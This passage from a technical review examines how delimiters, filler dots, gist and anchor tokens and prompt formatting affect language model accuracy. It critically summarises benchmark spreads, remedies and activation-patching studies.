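Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked at what such filler contains. They asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Adding dots or other filler before the answer raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%. They then paired questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the cached keys and values of 100 dots from the first question to the second. When the model answered the second question, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among its candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

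When the model had to add two facts, it also mattered which filler positions were copied. Copying only the 12 positions where a decoder could often read the first fact reproduced 93% of the effect of copying all the filler, while copying the other 41 had little effect. The dots at those 12 positions act as anchors, much as label words do. Extra computation and storage are hard to treat as rival explanations, because a model that computes something at a dot also stores the result there.

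Filler can also help in other ways. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that the gain from filler on one multiplication task remained even when the filler could not attend to the question.

### Forcing a summary into one token

A more reliable way to make a token store content is to block every other route to that content. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) placed a new "gist" token between an instruction and its input. The gist token can attend to the instruction, but later tokens can attend only to the gist token and what follows it. If the instruction is "Translate this to French", anything the later tokens need from it must pass through the gist token.

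They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with this mask, so that one token replaced hand-written instructions averaging 26 tokens. ChatGPT judged the answers against those of an uncompressed model, and a win rate of 50% would mean no loss. The gist model won 49.7% of comparisons on new instructions similar to the training data and 45.8% on the hand-written ones. A model that never received the instruction won 25.4% and 22.2%, respectively. The gist model had trouble reproducing exact wording. In one example from a second model, the instruction listed "Arts & Culture" as a category, but the gist model answered "Culture".

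Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Anchor-based Large Language Models*, extended the idea to running text. They divided it into segments and made the last token of each segment its anchor, using this mask:

- An ordinary token can attend to earlier tokens in its own segment and to the anchors of earlier segments.
- An anchor can attend only to its own segment.

They trained Llama 2 7B with the mask on about a billion tokens. One version used periods as anchors, and the other used a new token, which they placed at the end of each demonstration in the tests. Average accuracy on eight question-answering tests was as follows:

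| Anchor | No demonstrations (%) | Five, full attention (%) | Five, anchor mask (%) | Demonstration cache removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 64.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 90 |
| Added token | 65.1 | 68.5 | 67.5 | 99 |

Pang and colleagues put the loss at about 1.5 points, a large share of the 3.2 to 3.4 points gained from the demonstrations. The added tokens preserved about 70% of that benefit and the periods about 30%.

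This doesn't show that periods are worse at storing content, because the period version splits a demonstration wherever a sentence ends. An anchor can't attend to earlier segments, so the anchor nearest a label may have no access to the text the label describes. The same problem could explain why placing the added token every ten tokens lowered accuracy to 57.6%.

Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, removed that restriction. They inserted one to eight gist tokens after each sentence and let them attend to earlier gist tokens as well as to their own sentence. Ordinary tokens can attend only to their own sentence and to earlier gist tokens. After training on about four billion tokens, Llama 3.2 3B had these scores:

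| Gist tokens per sentence | Text tokens per gist token, recall test | Recall test (%) | Average of four short tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 100 | 59.4 |
| 1 | 17.8 | 3 | 52.7 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 46 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 96 | 56.0 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 98 | 56.0 |

With one token per sentence, the model failed almost all of the recall test. Four tokens per sentence were enough for recall, but scores on the short tests still fell by 3.4 points, so the paper's claim of "no significant degradation" is somewhat overstated. Other studies found similar limits. Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, report that gist tokens perform poorly on long texts even with slight compression, and that simple averaging does better. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) traces the bottleneck to the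 gist representations.

Tarasov and colleagues also found that adding a period after each label nearly doubled the score in one few-shot test. Each question had been followed by a line such as "label: 4" with no period, so the segment ran on to the next question mark. The score was plausibly lower because the model packed the label together with the wrong question.

### A token that only absorbs attention

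A sink token, which absorbs attention, needs almost the opposite mask from a token that collects content. *One Token Is Enough* adds a sink token that can attend only to itself, while every other token can attend both to it and to the rest of the text. The sink token cannot hold a summary because it receives no information from the text.

The token is meant for diffusion language models, whose natural sinks move around. Adding it during training raised the average on eight tests from 40.6% to 45.8% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 53.9% to 55.4% in one with 1.5 billion. *One Token Is Enough* also includes variations on the smaller model, with these averages on five of the tests:

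| Added sink | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7 |
| One token at the start | 46.8 |
| One token at the end | 46.6 |
| Four tokens | 46.2 |
| One token with its value vectors set to zero | 46.9 |

The last row is the most informative because a token with a zero value vector adds nothing to a head's output, not even a constant. It only takes weight away from the other tokens, much like the extra softmax term in the GPT-OSS models. The gain is strong evidence that these models benefit from somewhere to put spare attention. Four tokens did no better than one, whereas extra gist tokens greatly improved recall, as expected if only the gist tokens hold content.

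### Trained tokens and ordinary commas

These experiments show that a transformer can learn to store a sentence's content in its final token. But like SepLLM's trained versions, they are weak evidence of what an ordinary model does with a comma. Researchers who start from natural delimiters often add trained tokens too. *Anchor Attention, Small Cache* (2024) reports that line breaks make up 78.2% of the points where attention concentrates in CodeLlama-7B, but it still inserts a trained token after each line break.

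Two results suggest that these methods depend heavily on training. Tarasov and colleagues first trained only the vectors of their new tokens and froze the rest of the model. Recall was 0% with any number of gist tokens they tried, though this stage was also very short. Pang and colleagues applied their mask to the original Llama 2 7B, and accuracy with five demonstrations fell from 69.1% to 52.1%, well below the 65.8% the model scored with no demonstrations.

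However, the drop to 52.1% is weak evidence that ordinary periods carry no content. As written, the mask also hides the text's first token from every later segment, and Llama 2 models depend on that token as an attention sink. SepLLM's mask, which keeps the first few and the most recent tokens visible, did little harm on GSM8K even without training. Repeating the test on Llama 2 with the first token visible would show how much of the drop comes from missing content and how much from the missing sink.

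## Changing the single character between examples

Adding a marker to the end of each sentence raised some scores by several points. Replacing one ordinary separator with another can move accuracy much further, in either direction. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured such effects on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They varied the capitalization of field names such as "Answer", the numbering of options, and the separators and spaces between fields, but kept the wording and the demonstrations the same. Their measure was the spread over a set of formats p₁ to pₙ:

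spread = maxᵢ accuracy(pᵢ) − minᵢ accuracy(pᵢ)

With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. The largest reported spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. With 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. Trying more formats can only widen a spread, so studies that use different numbers of formats are hard to compare.

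Most single edits had little effect on accuracy. Sclar and colleagues found that 11% of them changed accuracy by at least five points when the model's choice was taken to be the most probable of the permitted answers, and 24% did when they checked whether the generated text began with the right answer.

Some single edits had very large effects, though. In a task that involved sorting passages into four kinds of stereotype, dropping the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The model could choose only among the permitted answers, so badly formed output can't explain the low score. That score is also far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the colons probably pushed the model toward particular wrong labels.

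Good formats were hard to predict. A format that worked well in one model often did poorly in another. When Sclar and colleagues edited a format twice in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, which is what would happen if the three accuracies were in random order.

### Thirty characters in the same place

In those experiments a newline always separated the demonstrations. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only that character. They tried the newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. With "#", the film-review prompt would look like this:

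```
Review: A warm and funny film.
Answer:Positive#Review: The plot drags badly.
Answer:Negative#Review: I loved every minute.
Answer:
```

Only the delimiter after the label word changes, and the newline inside each demonstration stays. The published settings leave no space between "Answer:" and the answer, whichever delimiter follows the answer.

They tested instruction-tuned models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. The table gives the mean accuracy on MMLU over the 30 delimiters, in percent, and the spreads in points:

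| Model | MMLU mean | MMLU spread | ARC-Challenge spread | CommonsenseQA spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.4 | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.3 | 45.6 | – | – |

(The paper gives Qwen's MMLU spread as 23.5 points, taking "#" as the worst delimiter with 41.53%. The full results show 40.05% for "$", which makes the spread 25.0.)

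The paper's most quoted claim, that the choice of delimiter can put any model at the top of the ranking, holds for the three small models on MMLU only if each model can have a different delimiter. Llama-3.1-8B scores 52.0% with newlines, which beats Qwen's 41.5% and Gemma's 49.2% when those two use "#". When all three use the same character, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 delimiters, Gemma with the other five, and Llama with none. A benchmark that uses one delimiter for all models could still mislead, since Gemma beats Qwen by almost eight points with "#" but loses to it by almost 19 with ":".

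### Outliers and low baselines

A spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so a single unusual delimiter can make it large. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with "?" and 48.9% with ":", but it scored between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28 delimiters. Without "?" and ":", its spread falls from 45.6 points to 17.6, close to that of the Llama models.

Gemma's smaller spreads also come from single outliers. On CommonsenseQA it scored 65.0% with "?" and between 79.0% and 81.4% with every other delimiter. On ARC-Challenge the outlier was higher than the rest. Gemma scored 69.7% with newlines, while the other 29 delimiters fell within 2.6 points of one another. Qwen's spread of 1.8 points on ARC-Challenge could easily be chance, since that test has only about 1,200 questions.

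The question mark gave the lowest score in six of the 13 combinations of model and benchmark, possibly because it makes each answer look like a guess. A prompt full of answers like "Answer:B?" may no longer look like a list of correct ones. Su and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The MMLU results for the small models are harder to dismiss. Each score is based on about 14,000 questions, so its sampling error is around half a point, while the standard deviation across delimiters was 3.7 to 6.0 points. These differences are real and involve many characters.

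GPT-4o's figure isn't directly comparable with the others. The interface did not provide answer probabilities, so Su and colleagues had to extract each answer from the generated text, using a filter they wrote after the standard one failed to parse the output. If a delimiter made GPT-4o phrase its answers in a way the filter missed, its measured accuracy would fall even if the answers were right.

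Such failures can be very large. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, gave four models the same questions with five sets of formatting instructions. Accuracy varied by an average of 76.3 points in Phi-4 and 2.4 points in Qwen-2.5-72B. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, Phi-4 usually wrapped its answer in code-block markers. The scoring software could read only 2.8% of its answers, and accuracy was 0.7%. Across all models, tasks and instructions, accuracy correlated with the share of readable answers at 0.825. Asking for JSON changes the prompt far more than replacing a newline does, so these findings don't explain GPT-4o's result, but they show why the raw answers to the "?" prompts would be worth reading.

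*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of scoring. In all eight open models tested, scores varied more across formats when the model generated its answer than when the answer was chosen by probability. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with generated answers and 1.5 with answers chosen by probability.

Even with its best delimiter, Llama-3.1-8B seems to score well below what it can do. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.8% on MMLU for the model with no demonstrations, almost 11 points above its best score here. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, so the comparison is rough. Still, something common to all 30 versions, perhaps the missing space before each answer, may have lowered the model's accuracy. If so, 18.3 points may overstate the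 effect of the delimiter in a well-formed prompt, because a model that already has trouble with the prompt is probably more sensitive to a strange delimiter.

### Does a larger model help?

Su and colleagues conclude that scale does not reduce the problem. Their evidence comes mostly from CommonsenseQA, where the spread grew from 29.1 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 40.0 in the 70-billion-parameter one. On the other two benchmarks, the larger model had a smaller spread.

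The CommonsenseQA result is fragile. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 52.2%, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B averaged about 80%. Adding one introductory sentence raised the 70B model's average to 77.8% and cut its spread to 17.9 points, but increased the 8B model's spread to 46.4 points. These results suggest some benefit from scale, though two models from one family are too few to settle the question.

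Su and colleagues also replaced the real labels in two classification tasks with names such as "class_00", so that the model had to learn the labels from the prompt. On Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy could range from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a newline separated the demonstrations. The gap persisted as the number of demonstrations rose from two to ten. This comparison is harsher than one between a newline and a semicolon, because a space also occurs between ordinary words and so hardly marks a boundary.

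### What the "attention scores" measure

Su and colleagues used a dictionary task to study why the delimiter matters. The prompt lists keys with their values, and the model must give the value of one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. They reported that, compared with spaces, newlines raised the "attention score" of the correct key by 25% relative to the other keys' scores (paired t-test, t = 15.59). They concluded that a good delimiter directs the model's attention to the relevant part of the prompt.

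The appendix shows that these scores come from feature ablation, which removes or replaces one part of the input at a time and records how much the output changes. They are not attention weights. A high score means the output depends on that key, but the information could reach the last token through the delimiter, through the value next to the key, or directly.

Feature ablation is an intervention, so in one respect it is better evidence than an attention map. But the result nearly restates the difference in accuracy, because if the model gives the right value more often with newlines, its output must depend more on the right key. The t-value doesn't resolve this, since it shows only that the difference was consistent from prompt to prompt, not that it was large or caused the correct answers.

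All 30 delimiters occupy the same position, just after the end of a demonstration, but the identity of the token clearly matters too. If a model needed only that position to store a summary, "#" should work as well as a newline, unless the tokenizer merges it with a neighbouring character. Changing the delimiter could affect what the model stores there, whether later tokens attend to it, or whether the model recognizes a boundary at all. The delimiters' scores can't distinguish these possibilities. Tracing the change through the model's layers requires patching.

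In *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined attention weights on a similar lookup task. Their keys and values were long identifiers made of digits and letters, with hyphens between the groups. Replacing each hyphen with "&" lowered LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's accuracy from 81.0% to 10.2%. This change is inside the keys rather than between them, so it may make the keys harder to match.

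Part of the effect may come from the tokenizer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy tended to be lower with characters that split the text into more tokens (r = −0.82). But LLaMA-2's accuracy also varied, even though its tokenizer produced the same number of tokens for many of the characters.

Chen and colleagues then examined attention from the final token in the last layer, and found that the better format for each model spread attention more evenly along the prompt. They turned this into a score for choosing a delimiter:

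μ = Σₜ [(t − 1) / (T − 1)] · aₜ / Σⱼ aⱼ

balance = 1 − 2 |μ − 0.5|

Here aₜ is the attention on token t and T is the number of tokens, so μ is the average position of the attention, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The formula does not measure how evenly the attention is spread. If half the attention is on the first token and half on the last, μ is 0.5 and the balance is a perfect 1, although the middle of the prompt gets no attention. Models with an attention sink at the first token may come close to this pattern.

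Replacing the spaces in half of the sentences with a delimiter chosen by this score raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy by nearly 30% on questions about ten retrieved documents. The gain may be real, but it is weak evidence that balanced attention caused it.

### Naming the delimiter

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which delimiter to expect. Su and colleagues added an opening line which says that the questions are "separated by" the chosen character. In the results below, each cell gives the figure without the line and then with it:

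| Benchmark and model | Mean accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 → 42.7 | 18.3 → 17.5 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 → 63.9 | 25.0 → 15.7 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 → 76.5 | 16.1 → 16.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 → 49.2 | 5.8 → 6.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 51.5 | 1.8 → 6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-70B | 68.7 → 70.2 | 2.6 → 1.7 |
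| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 → 57.8 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7 → 83.1 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2 → 77.8 | 40.0 → 17.9 |

(The paper's own summary swaps the "yes" and "no" labels for MMLU and credits Qwen's gain of 14.2 points to the smaller Llama model.)

Mean accuracy rose in all nine cases, but the spread widened in four of them. The line therefore makes the models more accurate but not reliably more robust, although Su and colleagues say it consistently boosts robustness.

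It is also unclear whether naming the delimiter is what helps. Su and colleagues reworded the opening sentence that already introduced the questions in the MMLU prompts, but they added a new description to the prompts for the other two benchmarks. The Llama models' large gains on CommonsenseQA might come from the added statement that the prompt contains multiple-choice questions with answers. Until someone runs a control with an introduction that doesn't mention the delimiter, Qwen's 14-point gain on MMLU is the better evidence that naming it helps.

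### Choosing a newline or an exclamation mark

Su and colleagues also recommend two delimiters, the newline and "!". These are the gains over each model's average delimiter, calculated from the full results and averaged over the three benchmarks, except that GPT-4o has only MMLU:

| Model | Newline | "!" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +12.2 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.2 | +5.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +7.0 | +6.1 |
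| Llama-3.1-70B | +5.0 | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −8.3 |

Both are good choices for the open models. For GPT-4o, "!" was the third-worst of the 30 characters.

The newline works well because text and training prompts often use it to separate items. Su and colleagues counted five delimiters in one public instruction-tuning dataset, and newlines made up 67% of the total. Frequency in that dataset doesn't explain the results for "|" or the exclamation mark, however. "|" came second with 16% but was among Qwen's worst delimiters on MMLU, while the exclamation mark did well and was not one of the five. Ending a sentence is not enough to make a good delimiter either, since "?" also does that and did not do well.

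### Training on varied formats

Su and colleagues tested whether training on many delimiters would help, as it ought to if unfamiliar delimiters cause the trouble. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary instructions, once with the normal delimiters and once with random ones in the template that frames each message. They report that the random delimiters did not help, and suggest that the training data was unsuitable because it contained no demonstrations.

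Another possible reason is that the model was barely sensitive to the delimiter after normal fine-tuning, so the experiment could hardly have succeeded. Its MMLU accuracy stayed between 57.0% and 58.1% across all 30 delimiters, a spread of 1.2 points, compared with 2.2 points after fine-tuning with random delimiters. On the other two benchmarks, both versions varied by only about two points. The paper doesn't report how the model behaved before fine-tuning, which would be much more useful to know. If it was as brittle as its 8-billion-parameter relative, then ordinary fine-tuning had removed that brittleness.

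Seleznyov and colleagues ran a fairer test of several remedies. They used 52 tasks, two demonstrations per prompt and eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their formats varied the capitals, separators, spaces and option labels, much as in the 2023 study. They counted the models in which each method reduced the spread by a statistically significant amount:

| Method | How it works | Models improved |
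|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | subtracts the model's average preference for each label | 6 of 8 |
| Template ensembles | averages the probabilities from several formats | 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | trains a small set of added parameters | 1 of 8 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy the most, because it was the only one of these methods that used labelled answers. It had little effect on the spread, and in one model it widened it. When the training data came from a different source, accuracy fell below that of ordinary prompting.

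Batch calibration needs no training. If a format makes the model favour "Negative" across a batch of reviews regardless of their content, the method estimates that preference from the batch and subtracts it from every prediction. It did badly when 90% of the examples belonged to one class, because it then treats a correct preference as a bias.

The correction's success elsewhere also suggests that, where it works, the format was shifting the model toward certain labels while most of the information about the input still got through. The correction subtracts the same amount from every example, so it can't restore information about a particular review that failed to reach the target position. This inference applies to classification with a fixed set of labels, and gives little evidence about looking up a key in a dictionary.

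Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, each with several prompt templates, and tested them on 11 datasets from unseen tasks. The templates differed in wording and structure, not only in separators. The simplest method, using a single template in each training batch, usually worked best. With this method, Llama3.2-1B scored 0.363 on its worst template, measured by overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.210 after training on one template per dataset.

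Putting all the templates for an example into the same batch worked less well. Different templates produced updates with opposite signs on 57 to 64% of the model's parameters, so the updates partly cancelled out. Two more elaborate methods, which penalize the model for treating equivalent prompts differently, mostly did no better than the simple plan. They made the model treat equivalent prompts more alike on the training tasks, but not on new ones. After every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57% of performance.

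### Newer and larger models

Models released since 2024 generally vary less with prompt format, although few tests change only the character between demonstrations. On ten of their tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues found an average spread of 3.2 points in GPT-4.1 and 4.5 in DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 in Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 in Qwen 2.5 7B. On individual tasks, the two large models still varied by as much as 8 to 10 points. Asking the same question in several formats and taking the most common answer cut their average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but each extra format adds another call.

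Two studies from 2026 found small effects in other settings. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, separating list items with a comma, a semicolon or "|" made no notable difference. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* compared ways of marking segments of a prompt, and Qwen-3.6-27B's average accuracy over 15 tasks varied by at most 3.7 points. An average can hide a large swing on one task, as Qwen2.5-7B's results on MMLU and ARC-Challenge show.

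In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues report a related pattern across 132,000 prompt variants with different wording, where higher average performance went with lower variance. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that scores near 100% has little room to vary. It also suggests that a benchmark the newest models have almost solved is a poor place to look for sensitivity to delimiters.

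Changes in wording still affect strong models. Kostić and colleagues replaced words in MMLU with synonyms, and accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 points across 23 models, with drops of 9.3 points in GPT-5-mini and 8.8 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models were not consistently more robust. But some of the synonyms changed the question. One rewrite turned "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Abraham Maslow's theory, into "Ladder of necessities", which a well-informed person might not recognize either. Rearranging the sentences without replacing words lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. Replacing a newline with "#" leaves the question's words unchanged, so a large drop there is harder to attribute to a change in the question.

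## Tracing a format change inside the model

A single delimiter can move accuracy by tens of points, and some models store content at their delimiters. Together these findings suggest an explanation, which is that a bad delimiter makes the model store or retrieve that content poorly, and the answer suffers. This rerouting explanation needs three premises:

1. Delimiters carry information that the answer depends on.
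2. Changing only the delimiters alters what the model stores at them, or what later tokens read from them.
3. That alteration causes the wrong answers.

The first premise holds for some models and tasks, such as Pythia-2.8b and its commas. There is less evidence for the second. In Mistral-7B, adding a start token moves an attention sink off the first period, so a small edit can change what a delimiter does. A new format could also leave the stored information almost intact but weaken its effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes this in a task where a model completes a sentence with the right name. After the researchers reworded the frame around the task, features for particular names were only 10 to 20% less active, but removing them had about half as much effect on the answer.

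The third premise needs its own experiment, because a model could store less information at "#" than at a newline but fail for an unrelated reason.

### Patching good delimiters into a bad format

Activation patching could test it. Suppose a model does well on the film-review prompt when newlines separate the demonstrations, and badly when "#" does:

1. Run the newline version and save the representations of the separating newlines at one layer.
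2. Run the "#" version and replace the representation of each "#" at that layer with the saved one.
3. Repeat this over many questions and calculate how much of the lost accuracy returns.

recovery = (patched accuracy − bad-format accuracy) / (good-format accuracy − bad-format accuracy)

If accuracy is 80% with newlines, 50% with "#" and 74% after the patch, the patch restores 24 of the 30 lost points, so the recovery is 0.8. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) uses a similar ratio, based on the scores of two competing answers, to measure how much of a learned prefix's effect a patch removes.

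These delimiters all come before the test question, so the causal mask keeps information about the question and its answer out of their activations. Patching them therefore can't copy a finished answer from the good run. A patch at the final token can copy one, and in the last layer, patching the answer token comes close to copying the output, so *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* leaves that layer out.

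The earliest layers are also uninformative, because before the first layer the patch just turns every "#" back into a newline, so recovery is complete as long as the tokens line up. The middle layers matter most, because the delimiters may have collected content by then. High recovery there would mean much of the harm still passes through the delimiters. Low recovery would be harder to interpret, since other tokens might already have picked up the effect.

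Even high recovery wouldn't show that the model needs the content stored at the newline, because a newline's representation also marks a boundary. A useful control would patch in newlines from a prompt with unrelated demonstrations. If those restored accuracy just as well, the model had been missing the boundary, whereas recovery with only the original newlines would mean it had been missing their content. Patching an equal number of ordinary words would show whether delimiters have more effect than other tokens.

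Nobody seems to have published this experiment, although several studies from 2026 come close.

### Punctuation in reordered maths problems

*Lost in Reordering* (Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. It rearranged the words of GSM8K problems in Hindi and Malayalam, which both allow fairly free word order, so the meaning stayed the same. Without demonstrations in the prompt, Gemma-2-9B-it's accuracy on the Hindi problems fell from 76.3% to 61.8%.

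They then chose 65 Hindi and 67 Malayalam problems that the model solved in the original order but not in the new one. They sorted the tokens into nine classes and patched one class at a time from the original run into the reordered one. Patching combinations of a thing and its quantity restored the most correct answers. Patching numbers, verbs or punctuation was also comparatively effective. Patches worked best between layers 5 and 25.

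The punctuation had not changed, since words could move only within the stretches between marks. The original run's punctuation representations could therefore help only if they depended on the order of the surrounding words. The punctuation result supports a version of the third premise, but for word order instead of delimiters.

This is weak support, though, because the restoration rates for the classes don't adjust for how many tokens each contains, and Nhayakkat and colleagues describe no patch of randomly chosen tokens. They also selected problems that the model had just got wrong, and some of those answers might have changed back after any disturbance. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) groups tokens in a way that would suit the missing experiment, with one patch for newlines and punctuation, another for the question's tokens, and a third for both.

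Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. When Llama-3-8B solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, they copied the activations of about 50 shared MLP neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one, only at the final token. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

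Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from its activation state. However, they patched from layer 16 onward, and a probe could usually decode the answer at the final token from layer 19. The patch may therefore have supplied the answer itself. That would show that the late layers can express an answer in either format, but not where the failed run went wrong. The model might have read the wrong numbers from earlier tokens.

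### Judgments that change with the answer format

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade text. In their opening example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. (A middling score and a "No" don't contradict each other very sharply.)

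One study used gradients to estimate which connections between attention heads and MLPs mattered when a model gave its judgment as a rating from 1 to 5, and which mattered when it gave a label such as "Yes" or "No". It calls the connections common to both formats a "Latent Evaluator" and the rest "Task Formatters". For judgments of grammar in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 heads analyzed worked in both formats, 9 only for ratings and 5 only for labels. In 21 of the 25 combinations of five models and five tasks, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the rating signal.

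To test whether the shared part carries the judgment, they saved its activations during a prompt that led to the top rating. They inserted them into a prompt where the model would normally give a negative label, and counted how often the label became positive, in percent:

| Judgment | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0 | 91.7 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
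| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | 50.0 | 96.8 | – |
| Yelp reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Preferred answers | 100.0 | 41.2 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 22.2 |

The transfer worked more than half the time in only 7 of the 24 combinations, five of them in one model. Six of the figures come from 26 pairs or fewer. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to formatters that don't accept the inserted pattern, but they acknowledge that the pattern may be specific to ratings. Their best argument for the first explanation is that pushing the same components along a single direction did change the output. Still, this table gives little support to an account that can explain both the success and the failure of the transfer.

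Even if this study's findings are right, they don't show that failures caused by delimiters happen late, when the model turns a sound judgment into an answer. The study changed the answer the model had to give, so something in the late layers had to differ between a prompt that called for "3" and one that called for "No". Replacing a newline with "#" leaves the permitted answers the same, so it doesn't require that difference.

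A failure that first appears in the last layers could still come from information at an earlier delimiter, because heads at the final token can attend to any earlier newline in those layers. The three shared heads in Gemma-3-12B are in the last three of its 48 layers, so even in this study, depth doesn't cleanly separate judging from formatting.

In one of the study's template checks, the circuits found with reworded instructions were about as similar as those found in two halves of the same data, but renaming the field labels noticeably reduced the overlap. This fits the evidence that words like "Answer" matter. However, a change in the circuit doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong, and the check didn't cover delimiters.

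### Where paraphrased problems diverge

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, looked for the source of failures in 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. In 341 pairs the second version had different character names, and in 336 it had numbers in another form, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". A "flip" is a pair in which the model solved the original but not the variant:

| Model | Flips, names (%) | Flips, numbers (%) | First divergence, flips (layer) | First divergence, other pairs (layer) |
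|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 17.2 | 19.5 |

These rates count only changes from right to wrong. The paper doesn't report how often the variant turned a wrong answer into a right one, so the net loss of accuracy is unknown. None of the pairs tests a delimiter; the symbols "$" and "%" come closest.

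To find where the two versions diverge, Han and colleagues decoded every layer as if it were the last and noted the first layer at which the most likely token differed. For Mistral's flips, this was around layer 9 on average. Pairs that didn't flip also diverged, only about two layers later, so the layer of first divergence predicted Mistral's flips only weakly, with an AUC of 0.579, where 0.5 is chance. How often the difference between the runs grew from one layer to the next was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.679. The analysis also focuses on the answer position, so it shows the layer at which the runs diverge but not which earlier token led to the divergence.

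Han and colleagues took 60 flips per model and, at the tokens that differed, patched in the representations from the original problem. This corrected 43 of the 60 in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They conclude that Llama's failures are localized, while Mistral's and Qwen's are spread over many parts of the network.

The zero for Qwen is suspicious, though. In the earliest layers, nearly all of the difference between two versions of a problem is still at the tokens that changed, so patching those tokens should almost recreate the original problem and rescue many of the flips, wherever the later damage occurred. One possible reason it didn't is misalignment. "$5" and "5 dollars" may split into different numbers of tokens, so a patch could have put a representation in the wrong place. The same experiment on delimiters, which is still missing, would have this problem with any delimiter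 that merges with its neighbours.

Zeroing whole components gave almost the opposite result. Zeroing the output of a single layer's MLP corrected 29 of Qwen's 60 flips, and zeroing a single layer's attention corrected 24. With 28 layers to try, one may well correct a borderline answer by luck. Many flips could be near-ties that almost any disturbance can reverse, and these are hard to distinguish from real repairs without a random control.

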